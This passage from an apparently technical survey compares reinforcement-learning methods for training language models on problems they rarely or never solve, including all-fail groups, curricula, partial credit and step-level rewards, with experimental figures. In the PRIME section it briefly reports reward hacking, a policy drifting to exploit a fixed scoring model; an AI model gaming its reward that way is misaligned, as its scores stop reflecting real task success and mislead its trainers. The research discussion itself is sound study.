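The maximum runs over the tokens of the same rollout, and α sets the strength. Suppose α is 0.1 and the highest entropy in a failed rollout is 2. The token with that entropy gets no penalty, and a token with an entropy of 0.1 gets −0.19. Le and colleagues reason that high-entropy tokens are often where a solution could branch, so the policy should stay free to try those branches again.

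RL-ZVP needs no extra rollouts, and its 5.2-point gain over GRPO is the largest of any repair in the table. How much of that gain comes from all-fail groups is less clear. In tests on the smaller model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 46.8% with GRPO and 49.9% with RL-ZVP. Using only the all-fail groups gave 47.3%, and using only the all-correct groups gave 47.8%.

The result is also sensitive to α. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 removed the whole gain, and tripling it brought accuracy below GRPO's. Le and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they report. About 70% of the gain in this test comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The larger run is more impressive, but its model reaches 83% on MATH-500 under plain GRPO, so probably fewer than 98% of its training problems were too hard for it at the start. Answer format may have contributed there too.

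Other groups have found smaller benefits from RL-ZVP. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a GRPO set-up on models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points on each of six averages. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on uniform groups, where its own token scores, which aim to track whether each token is correct, beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average. Entropy shows where the policy was uncertain, which is a poor guide to where the solution went wrong. In a failed rollout, RL-ZVP penalizes a confident, correct calculation more than an uncertain, wrong step.

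### Giving failures less weight

HPO, from Sana and colleagues, works on mixed groups. It uses Dr. GRPO's advantages but multiplies each negative one by a factor α between 0 and 1. It also divides each rollout's loss by the average response length instead of that rollout's own length. An adaptive version sets α to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, with a minimum of 0.4. Neither version requires additional rollouts.

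Sana and colleagues tested it on TeleLogs, where a model diagnoses faults in 5G networks from measurements. A model with 1.5 billion parameters finished with an average reward of 0.84 under adaptive HPO and 0.73 under GRPO. With α fixed, the final reward was 0.71 at α = 0, 0.83 at 0.6, 0.82 at 0.8 and 0.72 at 1. The sharp drop between 0.8 and 1 suggests that chance differences between runs may account for some of the gain.

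The stated reason for the method is that failures outnumber successes and so dominate the update. But advantages centred on the group mean sum to zero, so failures and successes carry equal total weight. A better reason may be that failed rollouts contain many correct steps. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge the individual steps in solutions to 500 MATH problems without seeing whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions to be correct. A smaller penalty on failures discourages those steps less, although it also discourages the real errors less.

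The gain in score was smaller where successes were rarer. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.65 with adaptive HPO and 0.58 with GRPO on the four-number version after 1,000 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which found the puzzle much harder, scored 0.23 with adaptive HPO and 0.20 with GRPO. After 200 steps, this smaller model was scoring slightly lower with adaptive HPO (0.17) than with GRPO (0.19).

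### Problems with no first success

None of these repairs supplies a first success on a problem that the policy never solves. Dynamic sampling discards the problem, GRESO samples it less often, and HPO multiplies zeros. RL-ZVP and 2r − 1 produce an update, but the verifier would return the same zeros whatever the correct answer was, as long as the policy never gave it, so the update cannot point towards that answer. The update can make the policy's outputs more varied or better formatted, and a success may then occur by chance.

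Larger groups and adaptive allocation can find a success if the success rate p is small but above zero, but they need about 1/p rollouts on average. For the 40-step task described earlier, which has one success in 1.6 million rollouts, the 13.1 million rollouts in Zheng and colleagues' dynamic-sampling run would yield about eight successes. To make progress on such a problem, the policy has to learn something useful from other problems, such as easier ones, or the trainer has to add information that the policy's own outcomes do not contain.

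## Experiments on tasks the base model almost never solves

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether step rewards can start training on a task that the policy never solves. The prompt lists the links of a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run outwards from a centre, and names the node at the end of one branch. The policy has to write out the path from the centre to that node, and earns a reward of 1 only if the whole path is right. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each (10×10), using four methods:

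- Dr. GRPO used outcome rewards alone.
- VinePPO scored each step by the change in the policy's own success rate, which it estimated by sampling continuations before and after the step.
- Progress rewards, the method of Setlur and colleagues, added a similar score to the outcome advantage but took the continuations from a separate prover, at first the best of four attempts by the starting model.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning changed the objective to at least one success in N attempts, which should encourage varied answers.

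All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. Sampling the continuations made each iteration of VinePPO and progress rewards about five times slower, so these two methods had about five times as much training time. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training, all four methods learned the task. VinePPO took fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO on these graphs, but if its iterations were again five times slower, it saved time only by needing less than a fifth as many.

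VinePPO estimated the success rate before and after each step from three continuations, and took the difference as the step's reward. On the large graphs every continuation failed, so all the step rewards were zero. Sampling more continuations did not help, and neither did using the starting model as the prover, because it almost never solved the task itself.

A policy that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly to the end would succeed 10% of the time on the 10×10 graphs. The base model almost never succeeded, so it must almost always have failed at following a branch or at reporting the result. None of the four methods used a checker that compared each node with the true path, which could have rewarded the correct part of an answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against step scores that depend on successful continuations, but it doesn't show whether an outside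 check of each step would have worked.

### Stronger provers that still failed

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried progress rewards with provers that could solve the task. They trained one model on 5×5 graphs and another on a mixture of 5×5 and 10×10 graphs, and these solved about 65% and 85% of the 10×10 graphs, respectively. When they used the best of four attempts by each model as the prover, about 50% of step advantages were non-zero with the first model and about 60% with the second. The policy still never solved the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the context window.

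Their explanation is that the provers were too unlike the policy. A partial solution may let a strong model complete the task but be useless to a model that cannot continue from it. They did not test this directly.

The provers' strength may also have contributed. If all graphs were equally hard, a prover that takes the best of four attempts, each with a 65% chance of success, would succeed about 98% of the time. A rollout's step advantages add up to its outcome minus the prover's initial success rate, so they would total about −0.98 in every failed rollout. Since every rollout failed, training on balance lowered the probability of whatever the policy wrote, much as a fixed penalty of −1 for every failure does.

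Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also produced degenerate text, which Prakash and Buvanesh attribute to very large weights on failures when the failure rate is close to 1. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the text stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. The method failed even on 5×5 graphs, which Dr. GRPO learned, so missing rewards may not be its only problem.

### Which easier graphs helped

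Adding easier graphs to the training data worked without any change to the algorithm. Each mixture below contained equal shares of its components, and Dr. GRPO received only outcome rewards:

| Training graphs (branches × nodes per branch) | Success on 10×10 graphs |
|---|---|
| 10×10 only | 0% |
| 5×5 only | about 65% |
| 5×5 and 10×10 | about 85% |
| 2×5 and 10×10 | did not learn the task |
| 5×2 and 10×10 | did not learn the task |
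| 2×5, 5×2, 5×5 and 10×10 | learned the task |

The result for 5×5 graphs alone explains most of the gain. A policy that has learned to search five branches of five nodes can solve about two thirds of the large graphs without having trained on any. By the time it has mastered the smaller graphs, groups of rollouts on the larger ones contain many successes, so ordinary outcome rewards can improve it further.

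On the other two easy versions, the policy learned habits that did not transfer. After training with two-branch graphs, it often explored only two branches of a ten-branch graph before answering. When branches had two nodes, it could look up the answer directly in the list of links, and it showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the policy solved only the easy half of the data.

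Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every available easier version of the task, since it is hard to know beforehand which will help. Their mixture of all four graph sizes shows that unhelpful easy problems need not prevent learning, but it included the useful 5×5 graphs. A trainer who has only unhelpful easy problems would still make no progress. In a post about the study, they add that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions also helped, though they deliberately left that option out of the main comparison.

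### How many successes a run needs

If the policy succeeds very rarely, rather than never, a larger budget may be enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much larger, using small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures a hammer is more likely to work. The model earns many rewards with the key, so most groups contain at least one success. Successes with the hammer are rare, and the researchers could control how rare by changing how often the pretraining games showed a switch of tools.

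When the switch from the key to the hammer occurred in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures in the games, nine of ten training runs with small groups learned it. When it occurred in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training reduced the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept reinforcing the key.

The best predictor of whether a model learned to switch tools was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches tools and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated this number from the base model before training. Over 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 such groups expected, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. The number needed for a 50% chance changed with the learning rate, optimiser and model size, so 35 does not apply to other set-ups.

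With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the prediction is that a run would need 40 times the original number of attempts to have a 50% chance of learning it.

Group size also matters. With the total fixed at 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs with groups of 4 learned the switch, but only one of ten with groups of 256 did. A large group often contains several successes, and the extra ones add little. When p is far below 1/G, few groups contain more than one success, so this advantage of small groups should mostly disappear.

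In a given run, the model usually learned to switch tools in all nine kinds of test puzzle or in none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool in one kind of puzzle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned the general habit of trying another tool after a failure from its successes on other puzzles. The 5×5 graphs presumably helped in the same way, since the policy often succeeded on them and they require the same kind of search as larger graphs.

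### Partial credit for programs

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave the policy partial credit on a task it had never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that accept or reject robots based on the coloured tape they carry. Their version uses a new programming language, so language models could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In the main set of problems, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

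Every update used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the reward took three forms:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 only for passing every test | Less than 1% fully correct for about 450 updates, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

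The share of tests passed is a poor final goal because a wrong program can still pass many tests. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct. But rewarding it as a warm-up made fully correct programs just common enough for outcome rewards to work. At 768 programs per update, even a 0.01% success rate would give about 35 correct programs over 450 updates.

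Partial credit was therefore essential at the start, but it was not a step-level reward, because the tests graded finished programs. The warm-up worked because two failed programs could receive different scores, which an all-or-nothing reward does not allow.

Training on easier problems could take the place of partial credit, but, as with the graphs, those problems had to exercise the right skill. Sun and colleagues first trained the policy on basic problems, then on one of two intermediate sets, and finally on the target problems. With the intermediate set on matching patterns of colours, the policy mastered the target problems almost completely. In the other set, the colours were treated as binary digits and the policy had to judge whether a number was large enough. This set was about as difficult, but after training on it the policy's success rate on the target problems was low.

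Neither method is guaranteed to work. On a harder set of Manufactoria problems called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, but no program passed every test. Partial credit can reward changes that pass a few more tests without leading to a complete solution.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the long wait before the sudden rise. They stored successful programs and added as many as three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The rise came earlier, but the policy then took longer to converge. Giving the policy its failed tests and letting it continue writing also brought the rise forward, but reduced stability somewhat.

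### Sub-questions as rewards and as hints

A trainer can break a mathematical problem, which has no test cases, into smaller questions with checkable answers. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prepared chain of sub-questions for each training problem. The policy first tries the original problem eight times. If fewer than half the attempts succeed, it tries again with a prompt that lists the sub-questions, without their answers, before the main question.

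For m sub-questions, the reward on the second prompt is

$$R=\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pi_i+(1-\beta)\,\Pi_m\,\mathbf 1[\text{final answer correct}],$$

where $\Pi_i$ is 1 if the first i sub-answers are all correct and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. With four sub-questions, a rollout that gets the first three right and then makes a mistake earns 0.375. One that gets everything right earns 1. A rollout that gets the first sub-answer wrong earns 0 even if its final answer is correct. This stops the policy from collecting credit for later sub-answers that it guessed, but it also penalises a valid solution by a different route.

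A second training stage returns to the original problems. It gives no reward for wrong answers, and for correct ones it uses a language model's judgment of the steps to favour useful and concise reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems from each of two data sets and averaged its accuracy over four science and mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | First data set (DAPO-Math) | Second data set (Big-Math) |
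|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 55.8% | 53.6% |
| Sub-questions only | 65.9% | 62.4% |
| Sub-questions, then step judgments | 66.4% | 64.8% |

The sub-questions account for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. They may have helped as rewards, or as hints that show the policy how to divide up the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the untrained policy was more accurate when its prompt contained the sub-questions, so they have some value as hints alone. A run with the same prompts but a reward only for the final answer would separate the two effects. The second round of attempts also gives the difficult problems extra rollouts.

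These problems were also easier than the graphs or the Manufactoria programs. A problem received sub-questions if the policy solved it less than half the time, and the untrained model averaged 26% and 19% on the two competition exams among the benchmarks. The study is good evidence that sub-questions can help on hard problems, but weaker evidence that they can start learning when the success rate is zero.

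### Starting from part of a solution

A hard problem can also become easier if the policy starts partway through a worked solution. Cai and colleagues describe reverse curricula, which build easier problems from the later parts of a reasoning process. In the 20-step example, the policy almost never succeeds from the beginning, but it succeeds in 17% of attempts when it starts from a correct 15th step. Once it has learned the last five steps almost perfectly, it can start from the 10th step and again succeed about 17% of the time. Four such stages cover the whole problem, and the policy receives outcome rewards often in each one.

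The reward still depends only on the final answer, so the improvement comes from giving the policy a partial solution. The method needs a correct solution to each training problem, and the policy learns the opening steps last. It may learn to finish the solutions it is given without learning to begin its own, so the final stage has to use the original problem without a partial solution.

### Worked solutions and curricula

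Training directly on worked solutions can improve a model far more than a short run of reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark in which a model diagnoses faults in the training of language models. A program grades each diagnosis and gives partial credit. The base model scored 0.311 on the hard problems. Supervised training on 1,200 correct examples raised the score to 0.785, while fifteen GRPO updates from the base model left it almost unchanged at 0.314.

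Fifteen updates are too few to show that GRPO cannot learn the task, since the Manufactoria policy needed about 450 updates after its warm-up before its success rate rose. However, Sagtani and Garg also ran 60 updates after the supervised training, and the gain on familiar kinds of problem was only 0.22 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, so those groups would have equal rewards even under partial credit, and drawing more samples would not help.

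Cai and colleagues' three-round curriculum combines a few worked solutions with reinforcement learning. In each round, they give the current policy 256 attempts at every training problem. They select ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that are slightly too hard for it, and a stronger model writes solutions to these 20. They train the policy on these solutions, then continue with GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current ability. If too many problems are beyond its ability, they include easier ones to keep rewards frequent.

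Across five models, pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. About 60 worked solutions are very few for such a gain, but it reflects both outside help and a better choice of problems. Separating their effects would require a run with the same curriculum but no teacher.

### Does outcome training only sharpen the base model?

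These experiments bear on a dispute over whether training with outcome rewards can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find, which researchers call sharpening. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made an influential case for sharpening by comparing base models with versions trained on outcome rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts increased, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

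Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In their experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Other results point to sharpening. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du, who matched the performance of trained models by resampling from the base model, using its own probabilities as a guide. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that the model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that the base model could not. Some of these changes are probably chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has only about a 54% chance of solving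 it at least once in 256 attempts, so the problem can be counted as lost or gained without any change in ability.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the benefit of training into finishing answers within the token limit, solving familiar problems more reliably, and solving new ones. It concludes that the gain rarely includes new problems. Finishing is worth separating from the other two because it probably accounted for much of the gain in Nie and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a related division by Qin and colleagues, who found that training mainly helped models carry out solutions they could already plan. Weak planning still limited them on less familiar problems.

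The choice of benchmark limits what such comparisons can show. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) points out that existing base models can solve nearly all the problems in popular mathematics benchmarks when given 1,024 attempts. Training can therefore add almost no solved problems on these benchmarks, but a trained model can easily fail on some that the base model solved. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparisons over many attempts and concluded that training with outcome rewards can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

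A clearer example comes from a task with more room for improvement. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications of programs, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of test problems the model solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. The final model solved 88.2% within eight attempts, more than the earlier model solved within 256. The earlier model was still improving with more attempts, but successive doublings added only 5.8, 4.3 and then 2.7 percentage points. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, it would never catch up with the final model.

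Sun and colleagues trained a policy to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, rewarding only fully correct programs. The training covered separate skills, such as handling gravity or a moving container. The policy then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these skills, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed close to zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat. In an experiment that *Primitives and Paths* also describes, Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual functions f and g but no combinations of them. Reinforcement learning could then teach it to compute f(g(x)).

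The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A policy can learn to solve a problem it has never solved if it gains the necessary skills from successes on other problems. Describing a solution as absent from the base model is also misleading, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. Training depends more on whether successes are common enough to learn from within the available budget.

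*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It finds that a model's internal features change little during reinforcement learning, so training mostly improves performance on problems that suit the model's existing features. Training on hard problems can still extend what the model can solve, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easier ones. In areas where the model has trained heavily, this forgetting can cancel out the new successes in the average pass@k. The gains are easier to see on unfamiliar kinds of problems, where the model forgets less.

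## Experiments in mathematics on learning speed and final accuracy

Researchers have tested step rewards mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and the written solution shows the steps. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. The final answers were wrong about equally often, but feedback on steps led to fewer reasoning errors. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues showed that human step labels help to select the best of many finished solutions. They did not train the policy on the resulting scores, so their success is not evidence about step rewards in reinforcement learning.

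*DeepSeekMath* compared outcome-only and step-level rewards in training, and its step-level variant of GRPO did slightly better. Setlur and colleagues put the gain from automatically labelled PRMs in such work at 1–2%. Papers on three later methods report much larger gains, and each method obtains its step signal in a different way.

### Values from sampled continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept PPO but replaced its value model with sampling. From the text $s$ at the end of each step, the current policy writes K = 9 continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success:

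$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is a continuation and $R$ its outcome reward. The advantage of a step is the value estimate after it minus the value estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. If two of nine continuations starting before a step succeed, and six of nine starting after it succeed, the step gets +0.44. The trainer uses the continuations only to estimate values, not to update the policy directly.

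These are the policy's own advantages, which leave the average update unchanged, so the benefit has to come from lower noise. When the true chance of success is 50%, a raw outcome has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, compared with about 17 for an estimate from nine continuations and about 24 for the difference between two such estimates. The method requires a lot of extra sampling, since a ten-step solution needs 90 continuations. It also depends on some of them succeeding, which is why it had no effect on the large graphs described earlier.

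### Progress under a helper policy

The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues take the advantages from a separate prover, a helper policy μ. The weight on a step is

$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h)+\alpha\,A^\mu(s_h,a_h),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the helper's chance of success, and α sets the balance between them. A trained network predicts $A^\mu$. To make its training data, the helper writes full solutions, and the researchers cut them at each step and sample further continuations to see how often they succeed. Reinforcement learning can then score a step by running the network, without sampling continuations each time.

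Helpers that are very weak or very strong give nearly every step a reward close to zero, as explained earlier. Suppose a good step raises the policy's own chance of success from 10% to 20%, and the helper is the same policy with several attempts, of which it keeps a correct one if there is any:

| Helper | Success before the step | Success after the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 20% | +0.10 |
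| Best of 4 | 34% | 59% | +0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 97% | 99.9% | +0.03 |

The best of 32 attempts nearly always succeeds, with or without the good step, so the step earns almost no reward. A helper can also be too weak. If the good step raises the policy's chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.2%, the best of four attempts gives a reward of 0.004, and it would take the best of about 700 to give 0.25. The right helper strength therefore depends on how often the policy succeeds, and it changes during training.

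In their toy task with a hidden sequence, Setlur and colleagues set the strength of the policy and its helper on a common scale. A policy that started at strength 5 learned well only with helpers between 8 and 15. With a helper of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. In tests on real models, the scores guided a search through partial solutions. The most useful helper for a two-billion-parameter policy was one that took the best of four attempts. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a nine-billion-parameter model was a better helper than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

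Strength isn't the only requirement, since the strong helpers that failed on the graph task may have been too unlike the policy.

### Log-probability ratios from a model trained on outcomes

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid both extra continuations and step labels. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ to predict whether a rollout is correct, and reads a reward for each token from it:

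$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The token rewards sum to a score for the whole response, and a logistic function turns that score into a predicted probability that the response is correct. Training on outcome labels raises the score for correct rollouts and lowers it for wrong ones. It does this by making some tokens more or less likely under $\pi_\phi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and these differences provide the step-level signal. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step-level training data brought no further improvement.

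With β = 0.05, a token that $\pi_\phi$ considers twice as likely as the reference model does gets a reward of +0.035, and one it considers ten times less likely gets −0.115. The advantage of a token combines the outcome with the rewards still to come. Without discounting, it is

$$A_t=\sum_{s\ge t}\big(r_\phi(y_s)-b\big)+\big(R-\bar R_{\text{others}}\big),$$

where $b$ is the average token reward in the other rollouts on the same prompt and $\bar R_{\text{others}}$ is their average outcome.

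In each iteration, the trainer does the following:

1. It samples four rollouts per prompt and checks their final answers.
2. It keeps only prompts of middling difficulty.
3. It scores the tokens, then updates $\pi_\phi$ on the new outcome labels.
4. It updates the policy.

In the main experiment, $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ start out identical, so every token reward is 0 at first. Any information the rewards later contain is what $\pi_\phi$ has learned from the policy's own successes and failures. The second step also removes prompts on which every rollout fails. PRIME therefore uses successes more efficiently, and its results have little bearing on a policy that never succeeds.

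Updating $\pi_\phi$ during training was essential. When Cui and colleagues kept a pre-trained scoring model fixed, its accuracy fell as the policy changed, an early sign of reward hacking. A scoring model that started as a copy of the policy and learned during training did better than one pre-trained on 500,000 extra examples.

### Learning speed

A more recent method starts from an existing PRM. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, introduced P2T, short for process-to-token, which spreads each step's PRM score over the tokens in that step. The table shows how much sooner each method reached the best score of its outcome-only baseline, or, for PRIME, the same training reward:

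| Method | Policy | Speed-up in training steps | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 9× | 3.0× |
| VinePPO | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 2.8× | 1.5× |
| Progress rewards | Gemma, 2 and 9 billion | about 6× | – |
| PRIME | Eurus-2, 7 billion | 2.5× | about 2× |
| P2T | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 3–4× | – |

The speed-up is always smaller in time than in training iterations, because computing step scores makes each iteration longer. An iteration of VinePPO took up to five times as long as one of PPO on the smaller model and up to twice as long on the larger one. A training step took 680 seconds with PRIME, compared with 531 with outcome rewards.

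The figure for progress rewards is based on training iterations, so it excludes the computation Setlur and colleagues used beforehand to sample continuations for training their scoring network. Outcome rewards do not require this step. P2T also depends on uncounted computation, since it uses a PRM that other researchers had already trained. Each P2T update also requires an additional forward and backward pass through that PRM.

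Kazemnejad and colleagues measured VinePPO's speed against PPO, which is a weak baseline. They used PPO's value model to rank five possible next steps and compared its top choice with the results of 256 continuations from each step. For most of training, the value model was hardly better than chance at finding the best step, so part of the speed-up comes from removing a poor value model. However, VinePPO also reached higher accuracy than GRPO and another method without a value model, on both grade-school and competition problems, so better credit assignment probably helped too. Every method trained on 64 rollouts per question, and VinePPO used the settings the researchers had tuned for PPO.

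These runs matched the methods on training rollouts but not on compute, because VinePPO also generated continuations. The time measurements include those continuations, and all the methods ran on the same hardware, so the 1.5× and 3.0× figures give a fairer comparison.

A direct comparison suggests that continuations are a slow way to get a step signal. Cui and colleagues ran 96 training steps on the RhoMath model with PRIME and again with VinePPO, which uses continuations. PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8% accuracy on competition problems, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4%.

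The size of a speed-up also depends on the measure. PRIME's 2.5× speed-up was measured by reward on the training problems. On the test benchmarks, PRIME scored 36.8% after 80 steps, about the same as outcome rewards after 240 steps, which would be a 3× speed-up. But PRIME's score was slightly lower after 160 steps, at 36.5%, so comparing single checkpoints is not very precise.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues followed the training recipe of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with outcome rewards. PRIME matched DeepScaleR's training reward in about a third of the steps, though the researchers had to estimate DeepScaleR's reward curve from a published figure because its logs were broken. PRIME used only about 25% fewer GPU hours, and the resulting model scored 32.1% on the 2024 AIME competition exam, compared with 33.9% for the longer outcome-only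 run.

### Final accuracy

A model that learns faster does not necessarily end up more accurate. If training with outcome-only rewards would reach the same accuracy a few hundred training steps later, step-level rewards save compute but do not improve final accuracy. Telling whether they improve final accuracy or only speed up learning requires continuing both runs until accuracy levels off, which few experiments do.

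The main PRIME comparison stops too early to measure final accuracy. All its runs started from a model that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 steps, the average was 36.9% with outcome rewards and 41.0% with PRIME. The outcome-only run ended there, while PRIME continued to step 592 and reached 43.9%. The seven-point gap between the final models therefore includes the effect of 352 extra steps. PRIME gained almost three points after step 240, which also suggests that 240 steps were too few to find a plateau in this set-up.

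Cui and colleagues also trained both versions for 800 steps, and PRIME still led by 3.7 points. With 16 rollouts per prompt instead of four, it led by 4.4 points. These results are the best evidence that PRIME does more than speed up early learning, although a longer run could still have narrowed the gap.

The gain depends on the training rule combined with PRIME. After 240 steps, it was 4.1 points with the leave-one-out baseline in the formula above and 3.6 with PPO, but only 1.7 with GRPO. More than half of the gain with GRPO comes from two more correct answers on a 30-problem exam. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, which used the same starting model, PRIME averaged 36.0% and GRPO 33.5%, but PRIME was about two points worse on both programming benchmarks. The tables in both papers give one score per method, with no spread across random seeds.

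Setlur and colleagues report a larger gap in accuracy between progress rewards and outcome rewards. They fine-tuned their Gemma models on worked solutions to competition problems and then on the models' own correct solutions, before training them with reinforcement learning. Progress rewards raised accuracy by 11 points on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one, and both gains were over 7 points larger than those from outcome rewards. The smaller fine-tuned model was the best helper for both policies, even though each policy overtook it within a few updates.

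The pass@k results from Setlur and colleagues are more direct evidence about the ceiling. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller policy trained on progress rewards stayed more than 7 points ahead of the one trained on outcome rewards. At 64 attempts or more, the policy trained on outcome rewards did worse than the model from the first stage of fine-tuning, which resembles the sharpening pattern described earlier. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference between the two policies to exploration. Outcome rewards discourage every step in a failed solution, while progress rewards still encourage the steps that helped, so the policy keeps trying a wider range of ways to begin a solution.

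An early lead can also disappear with more training, so a short trial can be misleading. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) includes a preregistered trial of a filter that chose which prompts to train on. Although the trial did not test step rewards, the filter also made groups more informative, raising the share with mixed outcomes by about 10 percentage points. The trained model, Qwen3-4B, initially solved 35% of the hardest category of competition problems. After an eighth of the training budget, the filtered runs led ordinary GRPO by 4.2 points. At the end, GRPO had reached 62.9% and the difference was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to +3.2.

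The researchers chose these problems because an easier set had left little room for any method to show a higher final accuracy. On that set, outcome rewards alone raised accuracy from 62% to 76% within three sixteenths of the budget, and accuracy then levelled off near 81%.

### Scores from an existing PRM

P2T is a step-level method with outside information, because its PRM has learned to judge steps from other data. The method estimates how much each token influences the PRM's score by asking how the score would change if a meaningless padding token stood in its place. A gradient gives an approximate answer for all tokens at once. For token i in step s, the reward is

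$$r_i=R_s\,(1+\eta\,w_i),$$

where $R_s$ is the PRM's score for the step, $w_i$ is the token's share of the total influence within the step, and η is 0.5. The trainer adds this reward to the token's GRPO advantage. Since the addition comes after the group comparison, it provides a signal even when every rollout fails.

Wu and colleagues trained several policies with and without these rewards, using eight rollouts per problem, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

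| Policy | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 48.0% | 53.8% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answers | 40.0% | 47.8% | 53.0% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% | 6.8 |
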